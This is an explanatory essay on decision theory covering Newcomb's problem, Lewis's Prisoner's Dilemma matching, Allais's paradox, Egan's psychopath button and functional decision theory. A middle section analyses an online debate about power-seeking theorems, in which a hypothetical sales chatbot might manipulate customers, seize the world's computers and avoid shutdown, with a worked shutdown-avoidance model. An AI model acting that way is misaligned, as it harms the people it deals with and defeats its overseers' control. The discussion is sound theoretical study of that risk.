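The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person can take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the person would take that box alone. The person knows all this.

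Some people would take one box, because those who do so nearly always leave with a million. Others would take both, because the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque one whether or not the million is there. The second argument relies on dominance, the principle that one should choose an option that is better whatever the state of the world.

Dominance reasoning can fail badly when the choice influences the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His reasoning ignores the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. This objection doesn't apply to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the choice cannot change what the predictor has already done.

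The choice is still evidence of what the predictor did. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, this is evidence that it will land heads next time, although the first toss has no effect on the second. Evidential decision theory takes such evidence into account, whereas causal decision theory counts only what a choice might bring about. For an option A and states S that the choice cannot affect, such as the contents of the opaque box, the two theories calculate

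evidential value of A = sum over S of P(S given A) · u(A, S)

causal value of A = sum over S of P(S) · u(A, S),

where P is a probability and u(A, S) is the utility of choosing A in state S.

Suppose that utility is proportional to money and that the person assigns probability q to the million being in the box. The causal value of taking one box is 1,000,000q, and that of taking both is 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 for every q, so the predictor's accuracy makes no difference under the causal rule.

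One-boxers reply that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. They can even agree that, before the predictor makes the forecast, a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box. But once the predictor has acted, they would still recommend taking both.

### How accurate the predictor must be

The evidential rule does depend on the predictor's accuracy. Call the accuracy p, and assume for now that it is the same whichever choice the person makes. Someone who takes one box finds the million with probability p, so this option has an evidential value of 1,000,000p. Someone who takes both finds the million only if the predictor was wrong, so the value is 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000. The evidential rule therefore recommends one box when

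1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000,

which simplifies to p > 0.5005. At exactly that accuracy, both options are worth 500,500. A predictor who was right 51% of the time would be a poor one, but evidential decision theorists would already leave the $1,000 behind.

The general formula is p > (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the smaller prize divided by the value of the larger. In Badici's example, with $1,000 in the transparent box and only $1,100 in the opaque one, the predictor would have to be right more than 95.45% of the time. Even with the original amounts, r may be somewhat more than 0.001, because a person may value a million dollars less than 1,000 times as much as $1,000.

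The predictor also doesn't need to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose it forecasts one box for 90% of the people who take one box and for 80% of those who take both, so it is right about only 20% of the second group. Taking one box still has an evidential value of 900,000, against 801,000 for taking both. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the probability that the million is there is more than a tenth of a percentage point higher for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer. Equivalently, the average of the two accuracies, here 55%, must exceed 50.05%.

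### Lewis's matching

The philosopher David Lewis was a two-boxer who wanted to answer people who dismissed the problem as too outlandish to matter. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, replaced the prison sentences with money. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or decline it. If a prisoner declines, the other one receives $1,000,000. One prisoner's winnings are then as follows:

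| | Partner declines | Partner takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Changing the column headings to "predictor forecasts one box" and "predictor forecasts both" turns this table into the one for Newcomb's problem. The same is true of the partner's table, so Lewis described the dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side.

The columns seem to be about different things, and most of Lewis's argument connects them. The forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a forecast, as long as the million depends on a process whose result could be used to make one. One such process is simulation, in which someone puts a replica of the person in a replica of the situation and sees what it does. The most readily available replica of a prisoner is the other prisoner, who is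 a poor one, but an accuracy just above 50.05% is enough.

Lewis concluded that the disagreement about the boxes is the same as the disagreement about the prisoners. People who would take one box, because one-boxers usually get the million, should also decline the $1,000 when their partner thinks as they do. People who would take both boxes should take the $1,000, however alike the prisoners are.

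In this matching, a prisoner corresponds to the person facing the boxes, taking the $1,000 corresponds to taking both boxes, and the partner's choice corresponds to the forecast. The matching preserves the options, the money in each cell of the table, and the fact that the choice doesn't influence which column applies. The causal rule depends only on these, so it gives the same recommendation in both problems. The evidential rule also depends on the probability of each column given each choice, which descriptions of a Prisoner's Dilemma usually leave out.

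A second gap appears if one starts from a dilemma other than Lewis's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any Prisoner's Dilemma can take the form of Lewis's table, with some larger prize and some smaller one. This holds for the ranking of the outcomes, but the sizes matter to the evidential rule. In the dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the evidential rule recommends cooperating if the partner matches one's own choice more than two thirds of the time. With 10 in place of 4, the figure is five sixths. A partner who matches three quarters of the time is therefore a reason to cooperate in one dilemma and not in the other, though the rankings are identical. (Badici's sentences fit Lewis's form exactly. The larger prize is nine years of freedom, the smaller is one, and the threshold is five ninths.)

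### What the prisoners know

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that some Prisoner's Dilemmas are not Newcomb problems, even when the prisoners are almost certain to act alike. As Badici explains the objection, a near-perfect predictor makes each choice almost conclusive evidence of a matching forecast, but two prisoners can be almost certain to act alike without either one's choice being evidence of the other's.

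Suppose Tanya is 99% sure she will take her $1,000, because she never turns down money. She is also 99% sure that her partner, Cinque, will take his, because his lawyer told him to. She sees no connection between the two choices. The probability that they act alike is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98%. But if Tanya declined, she would still be 99% sure that Cinque would take his money. The evidential value of declining is therefore 1% of a million, or 10,000, and the value of taking the money is 1,000 more, or 11,000. She should take it under both rules.

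Now suppose that Cinque is Tanya's psychological twin, and that whatever she does, even if it surprises her, there is a 98% chance that he does the same. The evidential value is then 980,000 for declining and 21,000 for taking the money. The table, the lack of influence and the 98% chance of acting alike are the same as before, but the evidential rule now recommends declining. So a matching meant to preserve the disagreement between the two rules must also preserve the probability of the partner's choice given each of one's own. Lewis's average depends on these probabilities. With the lawyer it is (0.99 + 0.01)/2, or 50%, which is just too low for the evidential rule to recommend declining.

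Badici accepts that Sobel's cases exist but denies that they refute Lewis. Cinque is a good replica because he reasons as Tanya does, whereas the lawyer's client merely acts as she does. Lewis had also allowed for partners too unreliable to create a conflict. In a footnote, he calls such a case a "non-problem", in which every theory recommends taking the $1,000, but adds that it might still legitimately count as a version of Newcomb's problem.

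This seems too generous. Newcomb's problem requires the million to depend on a process whose result could support a forecast of the person's choice, and Cinque's obedience to his lawyer is no evidence of what Tanya will choose. If it counts anyway, so should a coin toss that puts the million in the box on heads. Lewis could give up these cases and keep the claim about dilemmas between people who think alike, but that would weaken his reply to the objection that Newcomb's problem is outlandish. Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life, as Lewis pointed out, but how often the two rules conflict in them depends on how often people regard their own choice as evidence of someone else's. It also depends on the stakes, since few real dilemmas offer a prize a thousand times larger than the temptation.

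José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that a Prisoner's Dilemma can't also be a Newcomb problem. On his view, a prisoner faces a Newcomb problem only if both prisoners know that they are similar enough to simulate each other. But prisoners who know this can no longer take seriously the two outcomes in which they act differently, and a Prisoner's Dilemma requires them to take all four outcomes seriously.

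Badici replies that Lewis never required such knowledge. If a partner matches one's choice 51% of the time, declining the money has an evidential value of 510,000 and taking it has a value of 491,000, so the evidential and causal rules conflict. Yet there is a 49% chance that the prisoners act differently, so that outcome is not practically impossible. This case meets all the conditions that Bermúdez thought were incompatible, and it seems decisive against the general claim.

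Near-certain twins are harder to judge, because the disagreement between the two theories is close to a disagreement about whether very improbable outcomes can be ignored. To an evidential decision theorist, an outcome in which the twins choose differently hardly matters. A causal decision theorist asks what would have happened if Tanya had chosen otherwise. She couldn't have influenced Cinque, so Cinque's choice would have stayed the same, and the result would have been one of the outcomes that Bermúdez removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a predictor who is certain to be right, noting that the one-boxer gets a million but would still have done better by taking both boxes.

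Bermúdez's argument also depends on his reading of the clause about a predictive process. He takes it to require that the partner's choice agree with a separate prediction, and that the prisoners know it will. Badici takes it to require only that some particular process determines whether a prisoner gets the million and could support a prediction. On this reading, the partner's choice is that process, so it doesn't need to agree with a separate prediction. Badici adds that the prisoners know they are both rational and in symmetrical situations, which gives them some reason to treat each other's choices as evidence. That is plausible for many pairs of prisoners, but it is another assumption about what they believe. Tanya could know that she and her partner are rational and in symmetrical situations and still think that the lawyer had settled the matter.

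Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also judged Bermúdez's argument unsound and sided with Lewis. Mark Thomas Walker objected instead that the argument assumed the Prisoner's Dilemma to be harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem, and in effect challenged Bermúdez to justify this assumption.

### Players and predictors

Bermúdez rejected Lewis's view in 2015, classing the Prisoner's Dilemma as a strategic choice and Newcomb's problem as a parametric one. In a strategic choice, each player's rational choice depends partly on what the others choose. In a parametric choice, only the agent chooses, and the environment fixes everything else. Bermúdez argued that Newcomb's problem is parametric because the predictor isn't a real player, since it practically knows what the person will do, makes no real choice and doesn't prefer any outcome to another. Walker replied that the distinction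 could not support rejecting Lewis's view.

Badici answers the three reasons in turn. A reliable predictor can still be wrong, so it need not know the choice. The predictor could have acted otherwise, and the person's decision does not cause the forecast. Anyone who takes the role of predictor presumably prefers true forecasts to false ones, which is a preference among outcomes.

But a predictor who wants to be right is in a different position from a prisoner. A prisoner does better by taking the $1,000 whatever the partner does. The predictor does better by forecasting whatever the person does, so neither forecast dominates. A single Newcomb problem with this predictor is therefore a game, but not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Sobel, in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that only some versions qualify. In those, both the chooser and the predictor prefer a correct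 forecast of one box to a correct forecast of two. Lewis's claim avoids this difficulty because it matches each prisoner with the chooser. The predictor's preferences are not on the list, and neither of the two rules depends on them to determine what the chooser should do.

Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, objects that real-life dilemmas, such as those countries face over trade barriers and nuclear arsenals, are usually repeated, often with the same partner. In a repeated Newcomb problem with a predictor slightly better than chance, a person who always takes one box will do better than one who always takes both. Woodward concludes that we should be wary of applying Lewis's advice to common dilemmas.

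*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri, 2005) considers repetition instead. It uses Lewis's matching of the Prisoners' Dilemma with Newcomb's problem to apply results from game theory to Newcomb's problem. It recommends taking both boxes if the problem arises once and one box if it will recur an indefinite number of times, which may explain why both answers appeal to people.

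Comparing single rounds of two problems doesn't show whether advice carries over from one to the other when they are repeated, because that also depends on how one round affects the next. Suppose a predictor in a repeated Newcomb problem always forecasts that a person will do what they did last time. Taking one box today costs $1,000 but puts $1,000,000 in tomorrow's box, so even a causal decision theorist will do it as long as another round follows. If the predictor instead scans the person's brain afresh each morning, and today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's scan, a causal decision theorist will take both boxes every time. Each day looks like an ordinary Newcomb problem in both series, but only the first series gives the person a causal reason to take one box. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who punishes defection in the next round gives the same kind of reason to cooperate.

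### The chatbot and the string writer

An online dispute about power-seeking shows what can happen when a matching leaves out something less obvious than a predictor's preferences. It took place in the comments on Turner (2021), *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a post replying to people who thought that the power-seeking theorems Turner had proved with colleagues depended on arbitrary choices about what to call a state. A commenter called ofer had given the example of a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, every sequence of actions leads to a different state. The world becomes a regular tree, in which each state has the same number of branches and no two branches meet. Every state then has the same power, as Turner's theorems measure it, when rewards are independent and random.

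In the comments, ofer applied the idea to a chatbot that sells things. In this example, the chatbot's state is all the text in the conversation so far, including any messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser, so nothing can stop it from writing the next message. Turner agreed that all its states have equal power and concluded that most goals would not favour any particular messages. But ofer thought that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate or hack the customer, take over the world's computers and prevent anyone from interfering with the payments.

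Turner replied that ofer was switching between two models. A chatbot whose states contain only text doesn't represent computers or money. So ofer described a model that includes them, in which the state gives the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet. The chatbot's messages appear in this world as if by magic, which avoids the question of what happens when someone turns off its computer. Each sequence of messages still leads to a different state.

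Turner called the Earth-like world "literally isomorphic" to a process that only writes strings, one in each slot. Most goals for such a process don't favour any string over the others. If most goals favoured seizing control of the Earth-like world, the same would have to be true of the string writer, which Turner considered absurd. Turner described this as a knock-down argument and complained that ofer had not engaged with it.

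In reply, ofer argued that Turner's argument proved too much. Any world, however complicated, takes the shape of a regular tree if you add a log of the agent's actions that affects nothing else. By Turner's argument, most goals would then stop favouring any course of action, including avoiding shutdown, just because the log had been added.

### Two keys and three presses

In a small example, an agent has two keys, A and B, and three presses. If it presses A first, it shuts down and the other presses do nothing. If it presses B first, the next two presses take it to one of four end states, BAA, BAB, BBA or BBB. Including shutdown, there are five end states. Only the end state matters, and each one's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. All five end states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best policy avoids shutdown with probability 4/5.

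Adding a log that keeps recording key presses after shutdown creates four possible end states after A (AAA, AAB, ABA and ABB), even though the agent is still off and its keys do nothing else. The log adds no end states after B, because different presses there already led to different states. Each first press now leads to four of the eight end states, so if their rewards are independent, the best policy avoids shutdown with probability 1/2. If the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the log raises the power of the state reached by pressing A from 0.5 to 0.8, the average of the best of four draws. The state reached by pressing B has power 0.8 with or without the log.

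The logged world is isomorphic to one in which a typist types three letters, each A or B, on a strip of paper. Each press corresponds to a letter, and each end state corresponds to a finished strip. If each possible strip gets an independent random reward, the typist has no tendency to start with B, as Turner's argument requires.

But if the rewards in the logged world ignore the log, all four shutdown states have the same reward. There are then only five independent rewards again, and the probability of avoiding shutdown goes back up to 4/5. The equivalent rewards for the typist are one shared by AAA, AAB, ABA and ABB, and a separate one for each strip that starts with B. A typist with random goals of this kind will start with B four times out of five. This is not absurd, because three of the strips that start with A add nothing to the chance of a high reward.

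The matching between the two problems must preserve the distribution over rewards as well as the graph of which states lead to which. If it preserves both, the typist and the logged agent always have the same probability of starting with B. If it preserves only the graph, that probability can be 4/5 in one world and 1/2 in the other. Turner's argument counts against the claim that seizing control is best for most goals when every state of the Earth-like world gets an independent reward. It doesn't rule out that seizing control tends to be best for the goals people might actually give a sales chatbot.

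Turner made much the same point later in the exchange. Goals from the original world depend on what happens there. If one translates them into the logged world, they do not depend on the log and still tend to make avoiding shutdown the better choice. The tendency disappears only if one draws new goals from all those possible in the logged world. Part of the difficulty was that Turner was talking about most goals, while ofer had a particular goal in mind, the amount of money the client paid. ofer also thought that any wider claim should weight goals by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them, with simpler goals counting for more.

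Such a weighting would give a figure between the two extremes. If a tenth of the goals give independent rewards to all eight states and the rest don't depend on the log, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 4/5, or 0.77. ofer expected very few simple goals to mention the log. Turner was less sure, because a reward that depends on the log can make any sequence of actions best, and some of these rewards are short, such as "one point if the log begins with AB". Making an arbitrary sequence best is much harder with a reward that doesn't depend on the past. Turner invited ofer to write such a reward for Pac-Man under which a patient player would start by circling the level counterclockwise.

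### When the log stops

Turner also doubted that the log was like an ordinary part of the world. ofer had compared it to a security camera in a robot's room, which also records what the robot does. But a destroyed robot can't change what the camera records, while ofer's log somehow records the choices of an agent that can no longer act. With a camera instead of the log, the two-key world would still have a single shutdown state, and the probability would remain 4/5.

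ofer answered that the agent need not be dead. It might be a robot shut in a box, with no influence on anything outside, whose movements still make a difference inside. If the box is a small enough part of the world, this is as good as being dead for most purposes, but the states continue to multiply. ofer added that a world may contain a complete log without anyone putting one there. If its laws are deterministic and work equally well backwards, then the positions of all its atoms determine everything that happened before, including the agent's actions.

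ofer noted one exception. The present state cannot reveal which action the agent took if two actions would have had the same effect. This exception covers an ordinary shutdown, after which every press of a key has the same effect, namely none. The branches after shutdown then merge into one, and the world no longer has the shape of a regular tree. The boxed robot avoids the exception, because its movements still have different effects.

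### Who decides what counts as a state

Turner's original post answered the objection that anyone could get any result by redescribing the states. Engineers decide what the agent receives as its state, such as an image of the screen, and which actions it can send back. Those decisions and the rules of the game determine the graph. If Pac-Man's single "game over" state were actually a vast number of different states, most goals would favour dying at once, but Turner pointed out that this is a false claim about the agent. An observer may not know how the engineers encoded the states, but can't assume whichever encoding gives the desired result.

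Another commenter objected that the engineers must still choose an interface, and they could choose one with just three states: the start, death by the red ghost and living happily ever after. With independent random rewards, avoiding the ghost would then be best for a patient player only half the time. The commenter thought practical demands would rule out both extremes, because an agent needs enough states to play well and its designers want few enough to work with. Reasonable interfaces might then mostly lead to the same conclusions about power-seeking, but the commenter doubted that there was one correct encoding.

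Turner did not claim that there was. Turner proposed taking the underlying environment, considering the encodings that engineers might give the agent, assigning a distribution of goals to each, and seeing what the theorems predict. Turner thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but did not claim this. For a system that already exists, Turner seems right that the interface is a matter of fact. A forecast about systems that nobody has built requires a guess about their interfaces and a separate guess about the goals that go with each. The Pac-Man reply addresses only the guess about interfaces, because a screen image determines which differences a reward could respond to but not which ones it does.

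A small detail of the interface can change a problem's structure. The sales chatbot's world, for example, is a regular tree only if nobody can end the conversation when the chatbot writes something strange. If the company can cut it off and ignore anything it writes afterwards, all the messages it might have sent lead to the same outcome, and the world looks like the two-key world without the log.

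Neither Turner nor ofer settled which goals a claim about most AI systems should count, or what to do when the agent's own computer is part of the world. ofer asked how to model what happens next when that computer is down. Turner agreed that this was a complication and expected the theory to be able to handle it, but they set the question aside by assuming that the messages appear by magic. The two-key world suggests that the question is hard to avoid. With independent rewards for every end state, the probability of avoiding shutdown is 4/5 if the agent's choices end when it shuts down, and 1/2 if the model lets it keep choosing.

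## Building a counterexample to a theory of choice

Anyone who accepts the model of the two keys can calculate how often the agent avoids shutdown. Theories of rational choice are harder to check because they concern what people ought to choose, and nobody can work that out independently to compare with the theory's answer. Critics therefore rely on judgements about cases. They describe a choice, derive what the theory recommends, and argue that no sensible person would follow the recommendation.

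An argument like this can fail because the critic has derived the theory's recommendation incorrectly, for instance by holding fixed a probability that ought to change. It can also fail because the recommendation is right and the critic is wrong to call it foolish.

### Allais's gambles

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a challenge to expected utility theory, on which a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed it a year later in *The Foundations of Statistics*, with the prizes in dollars. There are two separate choices. The first is between

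- A: $500,000 for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing

and the second is between

- C: an 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk losing a guaranteed fortune, but when they will probably win nothing either way, they accept a slightly smaller chance of winning a prize five times as large.

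No assignment of utilities can produce this pair of choices. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning $500,000 a utility of u, and winning $2,500,000 a utility of v. Someone who prefers A to B must have u > 0.89u + 0.10v, which simplifies to 0.11u > 0.10v. But someone who prefers D to C must have 0.10v > 0.11u. Caution about money doesn't explain the choices, because for a person who cares little about the extra $2,000,000, v is only slightly higher than u, and that person should prefer C to D as well as A to B.

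The choices violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, should not change which of the two a person prefers. A and B both include an 89% chance of $500,000. Replacing that with an 89% chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

Allais put such a question to Savage over lunch at a conference in Paris in 1952, and Savage, whose own theory includes a version of the axiom, chose A and D. Savage later redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

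| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the draw produces a ticket from 12 to 100, choosing A or B makes no difference, and neither does choosing C or D. Only the first eleven tickets matter, and for those the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Savage asked himself whether he would rather have $500,000 or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the $500,000, so he kept A, switched from D to C, and believed he had corrected an error.

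Savage gave up his intuition, but other people may not. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people written arguments for both sides in 1974, most of those who had violated the axiom continued to violate it. The table also specifies that B and D win the large prize on the same tickets, which Allais's description leaves open. If D won on tickets 12 to 21 instead, its probabilities would be unchanged, but the second choice would no longer look like the first. Expected utility theory treats the two arrangements alike, but a person might not if they expect to regret losing on a ticket that would have won under the other option.

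Allais's defenders can also redescribe the outcomes. Leaving with nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 is arguably worse than leaving with nothing after a long shot. If so, the zero in B is a different outcome from the zero in D, and choosing A and D breaks no axiom. We can calculate how much disappointment this defence requires. Suppose that $500,000 is worth 1 and $2,500,000 is worth 1.2. The person will then prefer D to C, but will prefer A to B only if the disappointment is worse than −1, which means it hurts more than winning $500,000 would please. Some people may feel that way. But a defender who adds whatever disappointment is needed to save the axiom makes it impossible to break, much as Lakatos's monster-barrers did with Euler's formula.

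### The psychopath button

The philosopher Andy Egan proposed a counterexample to causal decision theory in 2007. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live with them than die. He is quite sure that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10, dying at −1,000, and leaving the button alone at 0, and gives himself a 0.001 chance of being a psychopath. Pressing the button can't turn him into one, so the causal value of pressing is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or 8.99. The theory seems to recommend pressing, although pressing would give Paul nearly conclusive evidence that he is about to die.

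The best reply concerns the figure of 0.001. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that Paul's beliefs about himself should change as he deliberates. Suppose, for simplicity, that psychopaths always press and nobody else does. Paul's probability of being a psychopath then equals his probability of pressing, so 0.001 means he is 99.9% sure he won't press. He can't stay that sure once he sees that his own theory favours pressing.

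As Paul becomes more inclined to press, he worries more that he is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse. If q is the probability that he is a psychopath, pressing and not pressing are equally good when 10(1 − q) = 1,000q, which gives q = 1/101, or just under 1%. He becomes more inclined to press when q is below that value and less inclined when it is above, so his deliberation settles with him about 99% inclined not to press. In Schwarz's own example, dying is worth only −90, and the agent ends up 10% inclined to press.

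The philosopher Arif Ahmed objected that causal theorists are committed to pressing anyway. His argument adds a second button that does the same thing for a small fee, but which people who aren't psychopaths also press. Everyone agrees that pressing the second button is better than doing nothing. In a choice between the two buttons, the psychopaths die either way, so pressing the first is better by the causal rule because it is free. Ahmed concluded that pressing the first button must be better than doing nothing. Schwarz answers that this inference requires pressing the first button to have the same value in both choices, when its value depends on what else is available. With only the two buttons to choose from, Paul becomes confident that he will press the free one, and therefore that he is a psychopath, so its value is −90 in Schwarz's figures. In the original case, its value settles at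 0.

So the derivation fails here, at least partly, because the theory recommends pressing only if Paul's opinion of himself stays fixed while he thinks. Soares and Levinstein (2017) reject causal decision theory, but in *Cheating Death in Damascus* they consider its answer to this case close to right once the probabilities can change. Paul still has a 1 in 101 chance of pressing. If pressing proves that he is a psychopath, an observer would value his prospects at −1,000/101, or about −9.9, when he could have had 0 by not pressing. But if ordinary causal theorists press about 1% of the time, it is no longer true that only psychopaths press.

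Ahmed (2010) argued in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's examples add nothing to the case against causal decision theory, and that anyone unmoved by Newcomb's problem can ignore them too. Soares and Levinstein retell a later example of Ahmed's that is harder to answer by updating. Death, a perfect predictor, has already decided whether to wait for you in Damascus or Aleppo, and you will die if you go to the same city. You value your life at $1,000. For $1 you can buy a truly random coin, whose result Death cannot predict, and use it to choose the city.

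Death is in one of the two cities, so the two probabilities add up to 1. However you revise them, at least one city has at least a 50% chance of being safe, and going there has a causal value of at least 500. Tossing the coin has a value of 499, so the causal rule favours keeping the dollar. But everyone who keeps the dollar dies, and half of those who buy the coin survive.

### The adversarial offer

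*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses similar arithmetic to build a case in which the theory's followers lose money they could have kept. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box she predicted he would leave. The buyer knows that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

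If the seller predicted that he would buy nothing, both boxes contain money. If she predicted that he would buy one, the other contains money. At least one box therefore contains money, so the buyer's probabilities for the two boxes add up to at least 1, and one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of holding $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50. His choice can't change what the seller did yesterday, so by the causal rule he gains at least $0.50 on average by buying that box, and he should buy it.

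But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that she predicted his choice and left that box empty. He pays $1 for a box worth $0.75 on average, so his expected loss is $0.25.

In Newcomb's problem, causal theorists who end up poorer can say that the opaque box was already empty and that they took the best option left. The buyer has no such excuse, because he could have declined to buy and kept all his money. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, since his purchase is evidence of that.

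Updating his beliefs as he deliberates doesn't help him. Suppose he wavers until he is equally inclined to buy either box. Each now has at least a 50% chance of containing money, so both still look like bargains. He stays undecided about which box to buy, but he is sure to buy one.

The seller doesn't need to predict the buyer as well as this, though a causal theorist might object that nobody could. If she is right only 52% of the time, she can put $2.05 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer thinks that one box is worth at least $1.025, but the box he buys is worth on average 48% of $2.05, or about $0.98. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors and had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, against people who had every reason to be unpredictable. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has the code can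 predict it perfectly.

He could protect himself by letting a truly random coin pick the box. He would then find money at least half the time and gain at least $0.50 on average. But the ordinary causal rule never requires him to toss the coin, because a toss can't have a higher causal value than the better of the two boxes. A seller who can see him toss a coin can also promise to empty both boxes if he does, and the theory then recommends that he choose without it.

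A more promising reply changes the theory so that the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the one that is worst for it. On some of these, the first box is probably empty, and on others the second is, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, by dominance. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention that this version avoids the loss, though it gives up the single probability distribution of ordinary causal decision theory. They call their case "a devastating counterexample" to the orthodox theory. That seems fair, since followers of that theory would lose money to anyone who could predict them slightly better than chance.

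### A function that decides

Evidential decision theory recommends declining the seller's offer, and so does functional decision theory, a newer rival. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, hold that people should treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. This matters when something else computes the same function. Two calculators that correctly add 34 and 42 must both show 76, even though neither affects the other. Similarly, if a predictor simulates a person's decision, the simulation and the person will reach the same answer.

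In the notation used for the other two theories, and following a formula in Soares and Levinstein,

functional value of A = sum over S of P(S if the function's output were A) · u(A, S).

In Newcomb's problem, if the function's output were "one box", the predictor's simulation would also have produced "one box", and the million would be there. The theory therefore recommends taking one box, as evidential decision theory does. The two theories differ when a correlation doesn't run through the function. Soares and Levinstein describe a house that may have termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. An owner who has the letter and pays can be confident that the house is sound, so evidential decision theory favours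 paying. But a policy of paying affects only which owners receive letters, not whether they have termites, so functional decision theory recommends keeping the $1,000.

### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, replied with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict which box you would choose. She put the bomb in Left only if she predicted Right, and she was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

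Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying $100 to take Right. The functional theorist reasons that if the function's output were "Left", the simulation would also have chosen Left, there would be no bomb, and Left would be free. So the functional theorist takes Left, even though the bomb is in plain view. This violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that people who are certain about the state of the world and the outcome of each option should take the best option. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy this principle.

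The theory's defenders accept that Left is fatal here, but they judge the policy rather than the single choice. Before the predictor runs the simulation, a person can have a policy of taking Left even on seeing the bomb, or of taking Right. The first policy kills them once in 10²⁴ times and otherwise costs nothing, while the second almost always costs $100. The first is therefore better on average for anyone who values their life at less than 10²⁶ dollars, which is nearly a trillion years of the world's present economic output.

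Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher who commented on MacAskill's draft, compares the objection to a gambler's complaint about losing a bet that was still a good one because the odds were excellent. Demski also thinks that a decision problem should always specify how people come to face it, and in Bomb that includes the predictor's error rate. A person who would take Left finds a bomb there only if the predictor makes a mistake, which almost never happens.

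MacAskill answered that judging choices by earlier probabilities leads to silly results. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities, avocado looks better. Demski replied that a policy can depend on what you learn, and that "take whichever I turn out to like" beats "take avocado" by the earlier probabilities too. Demski seems right. Following the best policy and using the new information lead to the same choice in the sandwich case, but to different choices in Bomb, because the predictor's action there depended on what you would do after learning that the bomb was there.

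MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's main mistake is to confuse which act is right with which decision procedure is best to have. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks about nothing else will lose to one who follows good rules of thumb. A causal theorist can apply the same standard separately to acts and to dispositions. On this view, it may be best to be someone who would take Left, but still wrong to take Left. Demski objects that the best procedure and the right act should agree. A causal theorist who could choose a procedure for future problems would often choose functional decision theory, whereas a functional theorist would keep their own.

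Demski's argument is a good reason to install a Left-taking policy before the predictor acts, but it is less clear that it gives the person looking at the bomb a reason to take Left. In the comments on MacAskill's essay, one participant argued that even a selfish person would want to bind themselves to Left before opening their eyes. Another, though sympathetic to this family of theories, replied that nobody had in fact bound themselves, and that a selfish person could then rationally choose Right. The first participant agreed. The second had also suggested that this matters less for AI, because designers need not give a machine that kind of selfishness.

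### Later attacks and defences

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and later published the criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*, including this case. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man might not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists and having them will only make him miserable.

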